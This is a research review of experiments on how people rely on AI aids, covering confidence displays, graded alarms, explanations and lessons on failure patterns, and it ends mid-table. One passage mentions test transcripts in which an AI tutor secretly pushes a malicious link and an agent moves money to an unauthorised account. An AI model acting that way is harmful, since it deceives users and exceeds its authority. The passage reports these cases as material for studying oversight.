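Students rejected more of the "somewhat confident" advice than of the "highly confident" advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Within each label, they were no better at telling right advice from wrong.

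The students departed from the ideal mainly by trusting "highly confident" advice too little. On missions with that label, they chose the right vehicle about 88% of the time, and would have reached 90% by accepting every recommendation unread. Their caution would have been worthwhile only if accepting wrong advice did more harm than rejecting right advice, and in this task both simply counted as errors. They treated "somewhat confident" advice almost ideally, and almost exactly as the other group treated unlabeled advice. Tatasciore and colleagues warn of the opposite risk, that confidence information can mislead people on the rare occasions when a highly confident aid is wrong.

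The lack of an overall benefit is also weaker evidence against confidence labels than it seems. Even an ideal reviewer would have gained less than two percentage points in accuracy from the labels, or about 0.18 in d′. Students differed so much that the experiment could not have ruled out a gain of that size.

The labels could have saved a lot of time, though. A student who immediately accepted all "highly confident" advice would have spent almost no time on half of the missions. Instead, students took about 10.8 seconds to make a correct decision with that label and 11.5 seconds with the other. They had little reason to hurry because they had no other task to do.

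The experiment also tested whether confidence labels work better when people can see the aid's reasoning. In one block of 100 missions, students saw the aid's calculations, as some of Gegoff and colleagues' participants had. In the other block, they saw only how it weighed the vehicles' capabilities. Showing the calculations raised acceptance of right advice from 86% to 91% and d′ from 1.81 to 2.15. Students also decided about a second faster, but they rejected wrong advice about as often (72% and 73%).

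On "somewhat confident" missions, students rejected about the same share of wrong advice whether they could see the calculations (75%) or not (74%). Tatasciore and colleagues had expected the low-confidence label to prompt students to check the calculations when it mattered most.

### When people make little use of the number

Bartlett and McCarley found that people can fail to benefit from graded confidence even from an excellent aid. Participants judged whether images contained more blue or more orange dots, with help from an aid they knew was right 93% of the time. In one experiment, the aid showed its answer with a number, such as "Orange 2.14", and participants knew that a higher number meant the answer was more likely to be right. In another, it showed only the colour. The aid raised d′ by 0.48 with the number and by 0.55 without it. In a third experiment, which showed the number again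 and awarded points for correct answers, the gain was 0.58.

An ideal reviewer would have gained about 0.3 more from the graded answers than from the plain ones. In all three experiments, participants with the aid were right about 90% of the time and would have done better by copying its answers.

One possible reason is that nobody told participants what the numbers meant. Given how the researchers generated them, 2.14 meant a 99.8% chance that the aid was right and 0.3 meant about 71%, which participants could hardly have guessed. But Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, repeated the task with clearer formats: likelihood ratios, confidence ratings, and verbal expressions of confidence, with and without a graphic. Performance was similar with all of them and still well short of ideal.

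People respond to confidence figures in some tasks, but it can be difficult to tell whether they respond well. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. An aid then gave its confidence that the image contained an enemy target as 75%, 50% or 25%. These figures were accurate. With clear images, the students reported a target 77%, 52% and 34% of the time, respectively.

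Spain and Bliss consider it a drawback of confidence information that false alarms also became more likely. When a clear image contained no target, students wrongly reported one 26% of the time if the aid showed 25% confidence and 63% of the time if it showed 75%. But images without a target were three times as common at 25% confidence, so for every 24 images at each level, students raised about five false alarms at 25% and about four at 75%. Anyone who uses such figures sensibly will report more targets when a target is more likely, and will therefore be wrong on a larger share of the few images without one.

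More worryingly, the aid's reputation changed the effect of the same confidence figure. Half of the students had an aid described as highly advanced, and the other half had one described as obsolete. When the images were blurred and the aid's confidence was 75%, students reported a target on 20.3 of 24 images with the "advanced" aid and 17.8 with the "obsolete" one.

### Graded alarms

Alarm designers have long used a coarser form of confidence information. A likelihood alarm system has several levels, such as "potentially too high" and "too high", instead of a single alarm. Suppose the CT tool marked 80 of its 144 flags as "probable" and the other 64 as "possible", and that 76 of the probable flags and 14 of the possible ones were right. The radiologist could act on the probable flags immediately, and would find 50 of the 54 false alarms by checking only the possible ones.

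The evidence for graded alarms is stronger than the evidence for the numbers on the coloured dots. Bartlett and McCarley list six studies that found better performance with graded cues than with binary ones, and two that did not. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, report that people have told true alerts from false ones better with three-level systems than with a binary alarm that goes off readily. They also suspected that adding a fourth level might not help, because users could simplify their task by responding to two of the levels in the same way.

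Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared a binary alarm with three-level and four-level versions in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*. Bartlett and McCarley count this experiment as one of the two failures, but Tatasciore and colleagues cite it as evidence of a benefit.

Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that graded alarms helped because the participants in those studies had a second task. This explanation fits well with the theory of checking. If confidence information mostly shows people where they can safely save time, it will be most useful to those who need the time for something else. Most professional reviewers need it for other work, unlike most students in experiments.

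But busy people may also overlook a confidence display. In an experiment in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, participants looked for potholes with a drone and could leave the inspection to its software or do it themselves. When the simulated weather turned bad, an indicator showed that the software had become much less reliable. Participants who had only the indicator kept using the software as much as before, although they would have been more accurate without it. Others also received a prompt when they relied on the software too much. Those who received a verbal prompt were significantly better at telling whether there was a pothole in the bad weather, although their overall accuracy did not differ significantly. An employer might therefore do better to interrupt reviewers when the aid's confidence drops than to display its confidence all the time.

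### Uncertainty in the words of a language model

A language model can state its confidence as a percentage or in words such as "I'm not sure". It generates these statements as it does any other text, so they need not match how often it is right. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini for a confidence figure with each answer, and the figures were off by 18 percentage points on average. Recalibrating the figures on questions with known answers reduced the average error to five to eight points. Developers can do this for a benchmark, but it is harder for everyday requests, where nobody has recorded which answers were right.

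Users often have to infer a model's confidence from its prose, which can sound more certain than the model's internal probabilities justify. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) had people estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of answers given with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. The model's internal confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people did. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect that internal confidence, people overestimated accuracy less and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

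The way an aid words its uncertainty can also affect what people do. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with them less and answered more accurately. They seemed to accept fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

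Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence*, found that people had difficulty detecting when an aid's stated confidence was too high or too low, and that both errors made them rely on the aid less appropriately. In a second experiment, telling people how well calibrated the aid was helped them recognise a badly calibrated one, but they then rejected too much of its correct advice, and their decisions did not improve. The warning apparently made people stricter without showing them which outputs to reject.

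*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. In the study, 108 people answered questions about planning meals for diabetes, first alone, then with an AI suggestion, and then with the same suggestion and one of six kinds of extra support. At the second step, they used the suggestions almost indiscriminately, giving up a wrong answer for a right suggestion 42% of the time and a right answer for a wrong suggestion 46% of the time. The 18 participants who then saw the AI's confidence next to their own became significantly more accurate (p = 0.004), while their trust in the AI did not change significantly. This evidence is only suggestive, because the group was small and its members were seeing each question for the third time.

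### Doubtful cases that the reviewer cannot judge

Confidence information, however good, cannot give reviewers the knowledge they need to settle a doubtful case. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict, with an AI model's help, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. People who saw the model's confidence in each case followed the model more when its confidence was high, as they should, but their final predictions did not become more accurate. The researchers suggest that, to improve accuracy, people also need knowledge that the model lacks, and participants had little to add on the cases that were difficult for the model.

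Xu and colleagues found a similar problem with a wider range of tasks. They selected the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, usually the bottom 10% of each dataset, and reported results for 122 of them. The model was wrong on 62% of these questions, compared with 31% of the whole test set, so low confidence did identify questions it was more likely to get wrong. They then gave 46 people the model's two most likely answers to such questions, with a short explanation of each. They do not describe showing these people any confidence scores, so the experiment tests how well reviewers handle doubtful cases, not how they respond to the scores.

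| | People without help | People who saw the model's two answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the model got right (46) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 points (p = 0.006) |
| Questions the model got wrong (76) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 points (p = 0.21) |
| All 122 questions | 28.4% | 38.3% | 9.9 points |

With the two answers, people were about as accurate as the model alone, which got 37.7% right. Their accuracy improved clearly on questions the model answered correctly, but not significantly on those it answered wrongly. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.5, hardly better than in the ten datasets Berger and colleagues pooled.

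Xu and colleagues describe this as overreliance, but people did not do worse on the questions the model got wrong. Four in five of their unaided answers to those questions were wrong, so they could seldom have corrected the model. The difference between the two gains is also uncertain. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives a p-value of about 0.09. The participants were experienced online fact-checkers but not experts in the subjects, and experts might have caught more of the errors.

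For the same reason, sending low-confidence questions to people could raise accuracy only slightly. The best rule for choosing between the model's answer and the majority answer of unaided people was right on 69.3% of all test questions, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and most of these could not be identified from the confidence scores.

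The researchers also tried showing confidence for parts of an answer. GPT-5-mini divided each question into an average of about nine smaller ones and answered them. The display marked in orange any answer with a confidence below 80%, and people had to answer those smaller questions themselves. The model then combined the answers into a final one. On factual questions that required several separate searches, this raised accuracy from 45% to 55%, though only 20 questions were of this type.

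The method failed completely on the 17 transcripts in which people had to decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one, an assistant posing as a tutor was secretly trying to make the user click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the task into ten questions about gardening, the topic of the conversation. In another, an agent moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 questions about spreadsheets and payments, answered them all with high confidence, and sent none to a person. Its confidence scores for the individual answers didn't measure whether it had asked the right questions.

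## Explaining why the aid errs

A confidence score can show a reviewer which answers to doubt, but not what might be wrong with them. Some employers therefore also tell reviewers why the aid makes mistakes. These error-cause explanations are easy to confuse with rationales, which give the aid's reasons for one output.

For the contrast detector that helped students look for camouflaged soldiers, "It looks for contrasts, so shadows can fool it" is an error-cause explanation, because it applies to the detector's errors in general. "There is a soldier here, because there is a dark upright shape beside the tree" would be a rationale. An aid that gives rationales for its right answers will also give them for its wrong ones, so the rationale would be the same if the dark shape were a shadow.

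### Trust lost and restored

The main evidence on explaining why an aid errs comes from *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003). In its three studies, students at Cameron University in Oklahoma did the soldier task with an automated aid. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after watching it make errors, they distrusted it even if it was reliable.

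In the third study, learning why the aid might err raised students' trust in it and their reliance on it, even when this was unwarranted. Students with an inferior aid relied on it as much as students with a superior one.

The explanation helped students with the superior aid, who would otherwise have ignored good advice, but harmed those with the inferior aid. It could have both effects because it leaves out how often the aid errs. "Shadows can fool it" is equally true of a detector that mistakes one shadow in 100 for a soldier and of one that mistakes half of them.

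Even without the explanation, students were poor at telling good aids from bad ones, since they distrusted even reliable aids once they had seen errors. In the earlier version of the task, they also behaved much the same whether they had heard that the detector was 60%, 75% or 90% accurate. The explanation seems to have raised everyone's trust from too little to a lot, without making anyone better at judging how good the aid was.

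### An excuse for past errors

Why would an explanation of an aid's weaknesses make people trust it more? One plausible argument has three premises:

1. A reviewer who sees the aid make an obvious mistake takes it as evidence that the aid is bad.
2. Once the reviewer knows why the aid made the mistake, they stop counting it as evidence.
3. The explanation doesn't help the reviewer recognise the next mistake.

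If all three are true, the explanation removes a reason for distrust and puts nothing in its place.

There is good evidence that obvious mistakes greatly reduce people's trust in an aid. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) describe a meta-analysis of 136 studies in which algorithms predicted human health and behaviour on average about 10% better than human forecasters. Yet people often choose an inferior human's forecasts over an algorithm's, and they are less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. But in the speed-dating experiments, people followed the model more after learning that it had been right only 80% of the time, presumably because most of them had done worse. Mistakes probably do the most damage when reviewers are sure they would not have made them, such as when an aid identifies a shadow as a soldier though it looks nothing like one to the human eye.

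The second premise describes something that can be reasonable. Suppose a student thinks the detector is equally likely to be good, erring on 10% of slides, or bad, erring on 40%. After one error, the chance that it is bad rises from 50% to 80%. But if shadows fool good and bad detectors equally often, an error on a shadowy slide is no evidence of which kind this is, and the chance should stay at 50%.

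What isn't reasonable is to forgive the error and change nothing else. If shadows cause errors, the student should trust the detector less on shadowy slides. Here are some invented figures for 200 slides:

| | Slides | Detector's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong shadows | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| No strong shadows | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| All slides | 200 | 40 | 20% |

A student who uses the explanation well will treat the detector as no better than chance on the shadowy slides and as 90% accurate on the others. But a student might instead use it to excuse the 25 errors on shadowy slides, count only the other 15, and conclude that the detector errs on 7.5% of all slides instead of 20%.

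A mistake of this size could lead reviewers at work to let through many more errors. With the costs in Lijo's example, a reviewer who believed a 20% error rate was 7.5% would check each output for 11 minutes instead of 16 and let through about 2.7 times as many errors.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the explanation. Telling students that shadows can fool the detector gives them something to look for, which could help. But if they see each slide for only three-quarters of a second, as in the earlier soldier experiments, they have little time to examine the shadows. This explanation also covers only false alarms. If the detector misses a soldier who blends into the background, knowing that it relies on contrast won't help a student who can't see the soldier either.

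Other explanations are even harder to use. A radiologist who knows that the CT tool was trained on one hospital's scans cannot tell on which scans to doubt the tool without also knowing what was rare in those it was trained on.

### Other reasons why trust might rise

The 2003 results fit the excuse argument, but they also fit several others. For example, people may feel more comfortable with a machine once they know something about how it works. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) cites earlier findings that explanations increase trust partly because they make a system seem transparent. It also cites evidence that explanations reduce trust when they mean too little to users, who may then underestimate the system's accuracy.

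Another possibility is that people trust a product more when its developer volunteers a weakness, because the developer seems honest. The sonar experiment supports this, since people who were told the mine-detection aid's false-alarm rate trusted it more, whatever the rate was. They were told how often the aid raised false alarms but not why, so the disclosure gave them little reason to excuse any particular error.

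Researchers could separate these readings by letting several groups watch the aid make the same errors and then telling each group something different:

- The aid sometimes makes mistakes (candour alone).
- The aid works by looking for contrasts (familiarity alone).
- The aid makes mistakes because of shadows, when the errors did involve shadows (a fitting excuse).
- The aid makes mistakes because of shadows, when the errors did not involve shadows (an excuse that doesn't fit).

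The excuse argument would be right if only the fitting excuse restored trust. If all four statements restored it equally, the content of the explanation would hardly matter. The difference is important in practice because an employer could make an excuse more useful by adding what to look out for, but people who respond only to candour might ignore the details.

### Admitting a limitation beforehand

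An employer can also explain a weakness before reviewers have seen any errors. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people in the United Kingdom who assessed an AI tool's predictions about skin lesions. The study used five briefings. One had no examples, one showed confident predictions, one showed unconfident predictions, and one showed one of each. The fifth also showed one of each, but included a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the AI's prediction a lot.

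Participants then saw 15 cases, each with a score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a map of the areas that influenced the prediction, and a reliability score that measured how familiar this kind of image was to the model. They rated how much they trusted each prediction and estimated its quality, with a bonus for accurate estimates.

Only the briefing about the limitation reliably affected how closely people's case-by-case ratings matched the AI's actual performance, and it mattered much less than which set of 15 cases they happened to see. Their calibration did not improve as they went through the cases, which is unsurprising because they never learned which predictions were right.

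The experiment doesn't show whether telling people about a limitation helps them catch errors, because participants only rated the predictions and never had to accept or reject one. They also found it hard to distinguish trust, trustworthiness and accuracy in their ratings.

The limitation would have been difficult to act on in any case, because someone looking at a single picture cannot see whether rotating it would change the AI's prediction. The tool could easily rotate the picture and report how much its prediction changed, which would turn a general warning into information about the case in front of the reviewer. The reliability score already does something similar for another cause of error, unfamiliar images.

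### What a usable explanation would contain

To help reviewers find errors, an explanation has to connect the cause to something they can see before they decide. It should also state how often the aid errs with and without that sign, so that reviewers don't just forgive the errors the explanation covers. For the soldier task, a better briefing might read: "The detector often mistakes shadows for soldiers. It is wrong on about half of the slides with strong shadows and on a tenth of the others. If it reports a soldier on a shadowy slide, look for a head and shoulders before you agree."

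Most of that briefing would work just as well if it left out the cause of the errors. A student can follow the advice about shadows without knowing that the detector looks for contrasts. Knowing the cause helps mainly with cases that the briefing doesn't mention. For example, a student who knows about contrasts might guess that patches of snow could also fool the detector. Making such guesses takes some skill and time, so an explanation of the cause is probably more useful to experts than to novices, and more useful alongside a list of difficult cases than in place of one.

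### Reasons for a single answer

Later researchers have mostly studied rationales, which developers can generate automatically for every output. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) calls such explanations faithful if they reflect how the model actually reached its answer, plausible if people find them coherent and understandable, and useful if they help people achieve their goals.

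A rationale can easily have one of these qualities without the others. Sun warns that a plausible but unfaithful rationale can give users unjustified confidence and obscure the model's failures. Even a faithful rationale, one that describes exactly how the model reached a wrong answer, can convince a reviewer who doesn't notice the flaw.

Many early experiments seemed to show that rationales help, because people who had an AI's answers and explanations did better than people working alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI alone would usually have done better still. In the income-prediction experiment by Zhang and colleagues, for instance, people alone were right 65% of the time, the AI alone 75%, and the two together 73%. People can get such results by copying a more accurate AI more often, without catching any of its mistakes.

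Bansal and colleagues therefore selected questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In their experiments, 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which either highlighted influential words in a review or gave a written justification for an answer to a logic question.

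People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, whether or not they saw explanations. But adding explanations to the confidence scores did not significantly improve their accuracy. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

In a pilot experiment, 150 crowd workers each judged 50 beer reviews with the help of a simple statistical model. They followed the model's wrong answers more often when the display highlighted only the words that supported its answer, which suggests one reason explanations may fail to improve accuracy. The effect was weaker when the display also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer, presumably because people were less likely to read a positive first sentence and overlook a negative ending. Bansal and colleagues then highlighted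 both kinds of words only when the AI was unsure, but this did not significantly improve accuracy either.

### Written reasoning from language models

A language model can write a fuller argument than highlighted words provide. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of explanation. Its 95 participants, about half of them trained tutors, judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by crediting the student's effort instead of just writing "good job". Each participant judged 20 examples with no AI, 20 with only a verdict from GPT-4, and 20 with each of three additions to the verdict: written reasoning, highlighted passages, or both. The researchers ensured that the AI's verdict was right 80% of the time.

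The written reasoning made people accept more of both the wrong and the right verdicts (p = 0.004 for each). Highlighting had no significant effect on either. Neither the reasoning nor the highlighting significantly improved accuracy. People spent six or seven seconds on each example when they saw only the verdict, and 10 to 13 seconds when they also saw any kind of explanation.

The fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* also used written explanations, but participants could open two documents the AI had based its verdict on. The AI judged eight claims true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. One group also read the AI's reasons for its verdict. Another read the AI's reasons for being more or less certain, such as a conflict between the two documents. A third group got no explanation. The 208 participants then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

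The table shows how often people accepted the AI's verdicts in both experiments. The last two columns are approximate because they come from each group's average rates.

| | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judging praise** | | | | |
| Verdict only | 83% | 71% | 0.41 | −0.75 |
| With written reasoning | 86% | 77% | 0.35 | −0.93 |
| With highlighting | 85% | 72% | 0.44 | −0.82 |
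| With both | 88% | 78% | 0.40 | −0.97 |
| **Checking facts** | | | | |
| Verdict and certainty only | 73% | 36% | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| With reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 0.98 | −0.22 |
| With reasons for the certainty | 71% | 32% | 1.03 | −0.05 |

Within each experiment, people told right verdicts from wrong ones about equally well, whatever explanation they saw. Seeing reasons for a verdict made them somewhat more willing to accept verdicts in general.

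The differences between the fact-checking groups were not significant, and *Show me the evidence* concludes that explanations need not lead to overreliance when people have access to the evidence. That may be true, but the two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Reasons for the verdict raised acceptance of wrong verdicts by four percentage points in the fact-checking experiment, compared with about seven for written reasoning in the tutoring experiment. Each fact-checker saw only four wrong verdicts, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of this size. People who saw reasons for the certainty accepted the fewest wrong verdicts, which is more promising, but this difference could also be due to chance. Some participants found these explanations contradictory and confusing.

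The overreliance in the tutoring experiment is also less alarming than it looks. On the same kinds of examples, people who saw no verdict gave the AI's wrong answer 53% of the time, so those who saw the verdicts would probably have made most of the shared mistakes anyway. And because the AI was right four times out of five, accepting its verdicts more readily helped more often than it hurt. The trained tutors, who were more sceptical than the other participants, accepted fewer wrong verdicts but rejected more right ones, and were less accurate overall. With an AI that was right only half the time, the same written reasoning would probably have lowered people's accuracy.

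### Why people accept answers that come with reasons

Reviewers can't learn much from a rationale they don't read. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) were surprised to find that many participants in an online study spent little time on the AI's explanations and did not always consider them in detail.

The mere presence of an explanation may still influence such people. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites research in which people took explanations as a general sign of competence instead of judging the content of each one. It also describes a study of GPT-4's advice in neuroradiology, in which detailed and fluent explanations led people to defer to the model even when its recommendation was wrong. Some of the model's worst errors were confident recommendations of non-standard protocols for nonsensical reasons. Explanations of why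 an aid errs could have a similar effect, since a developer who can explain a machine's faults appears to understand the machine.

But an explanation doesn't always make people more compliant. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess, with an AI's help, whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some saw plausible explanations that did not reflect how the AI had reached its prediction. These people were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation, and participants tended to stick with their own intuitions. Perhaps this is because most people have opinions about pop songs, and a reason they disagree with gives them something to object to. Someone who knows little about neuroradiology has no such opinions to rely on.

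Even reviewers who notice a bad reason may not reject the answer. Chen and colleagues discuss an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong. But when the AI's answer was right and its explanation flawed, most people tried to reconcile the two instead of doubting the answer. They were more likely to question the AI if its written and visual explanations contradicted each other. This suggests that people become suspicious only when they see a conflict, and a single well-written rationale seldom contains one.

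### When a rationale makes checking cheaper

Rationales have helped most clearly when checking the reason was much easier than solving the problem. The highlighted paths in the maze experiments are one example. Another is the aid's calculations in the vehicle-selection task, where people could compare a few numbers with the mission's conditions instead of working everything out themselves. These calculations mainly helped people accept correct recommendations.

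In a similar example from the fact-checking experiment, the claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged the claim false, though with only 31% certainty. As one of its reasons, it quoted a sentence from one of the two documents, which said that a windmill at a good site could repay that energy in three years or less. A reader could find that sentence in the document more quickly than they could read both documents and reach a verdict from scratch.

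People who saw written explanations looked at less of the evidence. Among those without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 57% of those given reasons for the verdict and 55% of those given reasons for the certainty. Since all three groups judged the AI about equally well, the explanations may have saved people some work without making them careless. Some participants reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations, especially where an explanation did not match the evidence.

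Having the evidence one click away on the same screen probably helped. Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that provided links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links. An employer who wants reviewers to verify an AI's reasons should therefore put the evidence beside the reasons.

However, a rationale only helps reviewers check what it mentions. If the AI quotes one sentence from a document and ignores another that contradicts it, a reviewer who looks up the quotation will find it accurate and may stop there. Similarly, a reviewer who verified all of GPT-5-mini's answers about gardening would still have missed the malicious link. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends making users answer a question such as "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?" before they can accept a recommendation. This at least gives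 reviewers a reason to look beyond the evidence the AI cited.

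## Telling reviewers which cases the aid gets wrong

A failure pattern describes a recognisable kind of case on which the aid is often wrong. "The detector is wrong on half of the slides with strong shadows" is a failure pattern, whereas "Shadows can fool the detector" gives a general cause of error. To use the pattern, a student only has to see whether a slide has strong shadows.

Reviewers cannot use a pattern in the aid's errors if they need the right answer to recognise it. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) told people that an image model detected traffic lights with 90% accuracy on images with more than five lights, 62% on images with one to four, and 86% on images with none. Someone trying to work out whether a blurred image contains a traffic light cannot tell which figure applies.

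The CT tool's two error patterns from the start of the report also differ in this way. A radiologist can see that a flagged spot looks like a calcium deposit and doubt the flag, but cannot identify the scans on which the tool missed a thin bleed without finding the bleed themselves. Knowing that the tool misses thin bleeds can only help them decide where to look on every unflagged scan.

### Coverage and error ratio

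Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for deciding which patterns are worth teaching:

coverage = wrong outputs that fit the pattern / all wrong outputs

error ratio = wrong outputs that fit the pattern / right outputs that fit the pattern

An error ratio of 0.5 means one wrong output for every two right ones, or an error rate of one in three. The table shows both measures for three invented patterns in the CT tool's 1,000 scans.

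| Pattern | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient is over 50 | 45 | 555 | 70% | 0.08 |
| The tool flags a spot that looks like a calcium deposit | 30 | 10 | 47% | 3.0 |
| The patient has a metal clip from earlier surgery | 2 | 1 | 3% | 2.0 |
| All scans | 64 | 936 | 100% | 0.07 |

The first pattern covers most of the errors but is too broad to use. The tool's error rate for patients over 50 is 7.5%, not much higher than the 6.4% for all scans, and the radiologist would have to recheck 600 scans to find 45 errors. The third pattern is a good sign of an error but too rare to matter much. The second is worth teaching, because the 40 scans that fit it contain nearly half of the errors.

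Stringham and colleagues treat an error ratio of 0.5 or more as high enough in their own analysis, but stress that the right threshold depends on the stakes. In medicine, even 0.33 (one output in four wrong) may justify a warning. The threshold should also depend on what reviewers do with the warning. Their example guideline is not to use the model for linear equations in one variable. If people follow such a rule at an error ratio of 0.5, they give up two right answers for each wrong one they avoid. If they only check those answers more carefully, they needn't lose any right ones.

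Coverage also gives every error equal weight. The CT tool's ten missed bleeds make up 16% of its errors, so a pattern that described all ten would have a third of the calcium pattern's coverage, even though missed bleeds are the errors most likely to harm a patient. An employer could instead weight each error by the harm it does.

### From a record of errors to a lesson

Stringham and colleagues divide the work of finding and teaching patterns into four stages:

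1. Run the model on cases with known answers, and separate those it got right from those it got wrong.
2. Find groups of similar cases on which it often fails, and describe each group in words.
3. Turn the descriptions into advice and teach it to users, with practice questions.
4. Test whether the users have benefited.

Mozannar and colleagues were the first to carry out all four stages. In an earlier study, they had left the second stage to users, who looked at examples and wrote their own descriptions. Only half of the users described the patterns correctly, and those who did performed significantly better than the rest.

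In the 2023 study, software placed similar cases close together in a mathematical space, then searched for neighbourhoods where people wrongly relied on the AI or wrongly ignored it. A language model described each neighbourhood. The software then looked for counterexamples, such as a case that matched the description but lay outside the neighbourhood, and the language model revised its description. One description began as highways at night in any weather, and after two rounds of counterexamples it also specified little traffic.

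Each lesson started with a case from one neighbourhood. People answered it with the AI's help and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then read the description, saw how accurate the AI and other people were on such cases, and got advice to use the AI or ignore it. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

### Traffic lights and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested these lessons on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road images with help from an image model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, which gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation.

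| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | | |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| **How often people chose to use the AI's answer** | | |
| No lessons | 16.5% | 40.0% |
| After lessons | 25.5% | 40.6% |

With traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by about five percentage points (p = 0.04) and use of the AI by nine. People also answered about two seconds faster. With exam questions, the lessons had no significant effect on accuracy and hardly changed how often people used the AI.

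The traffic-light result is good evidence for the lessons as a whole, but weaker evidence for the descriptions. Another group practised on examples with feedback but saw no descriptions, and was right 80.4% of the time. The 2.2-point gap between this group and the one with full lessons could easily be due to chance. Many of the descriptions were also very vague. One described city streets and highways with varying weather, traffic and signs, which fits almost any picture taken from a car, so it is hard to see how anyone could have used it to decide when to trust the AI.

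Mozannar and colleagues also displayed the relevant advice beside each case. People who had taken the traffic-light lessons and saw this advice used the AI's answer 66.5% of the time, but were no more accurate than people without it. On the exam questions, people who saw the advice without any lessons scored 69.8%, about five points below those who had neither, but the difference was not quite significant.

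### Why the exam lessons made no difference

Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the exam lessons failed because GPT-3.5 was so much better than the participants, and because its explanations often expressed uncertainty, which already warned people to be careful. Stringham and colleagues considered three other explanations: that the model's errors had no teachable patterns, that the software described the patterns badly, or that team accuracy was the wrong measure.

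They rejected the first because, when they grouped questions by existing labels such as school subject or mathematical skill, they found several groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5. On a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, had only one, which covered 11.2%. These counts exclude one skill as an outlier because accuracy on it was 0%, though users would surely want to be warned about it.

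The second explanation has some support. Stringham and colleagues tested whether four automatic methods could rediscover the known patterns. Another language model rated each match from 1 to 5, where 3 means that the description omits important details. The simplest method, which gave a language model all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, averaged between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and the subject. Mozannar and colleagues' method averaged between 2.4 and 3.1. For errors in abstract algebra, for example, its description was "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", while the simplest method mentioned field extensions and eigenvectors.

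But poor descriptions probably don't explain why the exam lessons failed. The software had the subject names to work with, and most of the exam descriptions were clear, such as "Questions related to psychology and neuroscience." The vague descriptions were for traffic lights, and those lessons worked.

The third explanation is more convincing. If someone knows that the AI is bad at a certain kind of question but can't answer such questions themselves, the warning cannot improve the team's accuracy. People working alone got barely half of the exam questions right, so this must have happened often.

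Stringham and colleagues therefore tested whether people could predict when the AI would fail. After a pilot in which many crowd workers misunderstood the task, they recruited 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. For each of 20 exam questions, participants said whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then learned Mozannar and colleagues' descriptions and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 improved (p = 0.0009), and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

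The results varied greatly by topic:

| Topic | Correct before lessons | Correct after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
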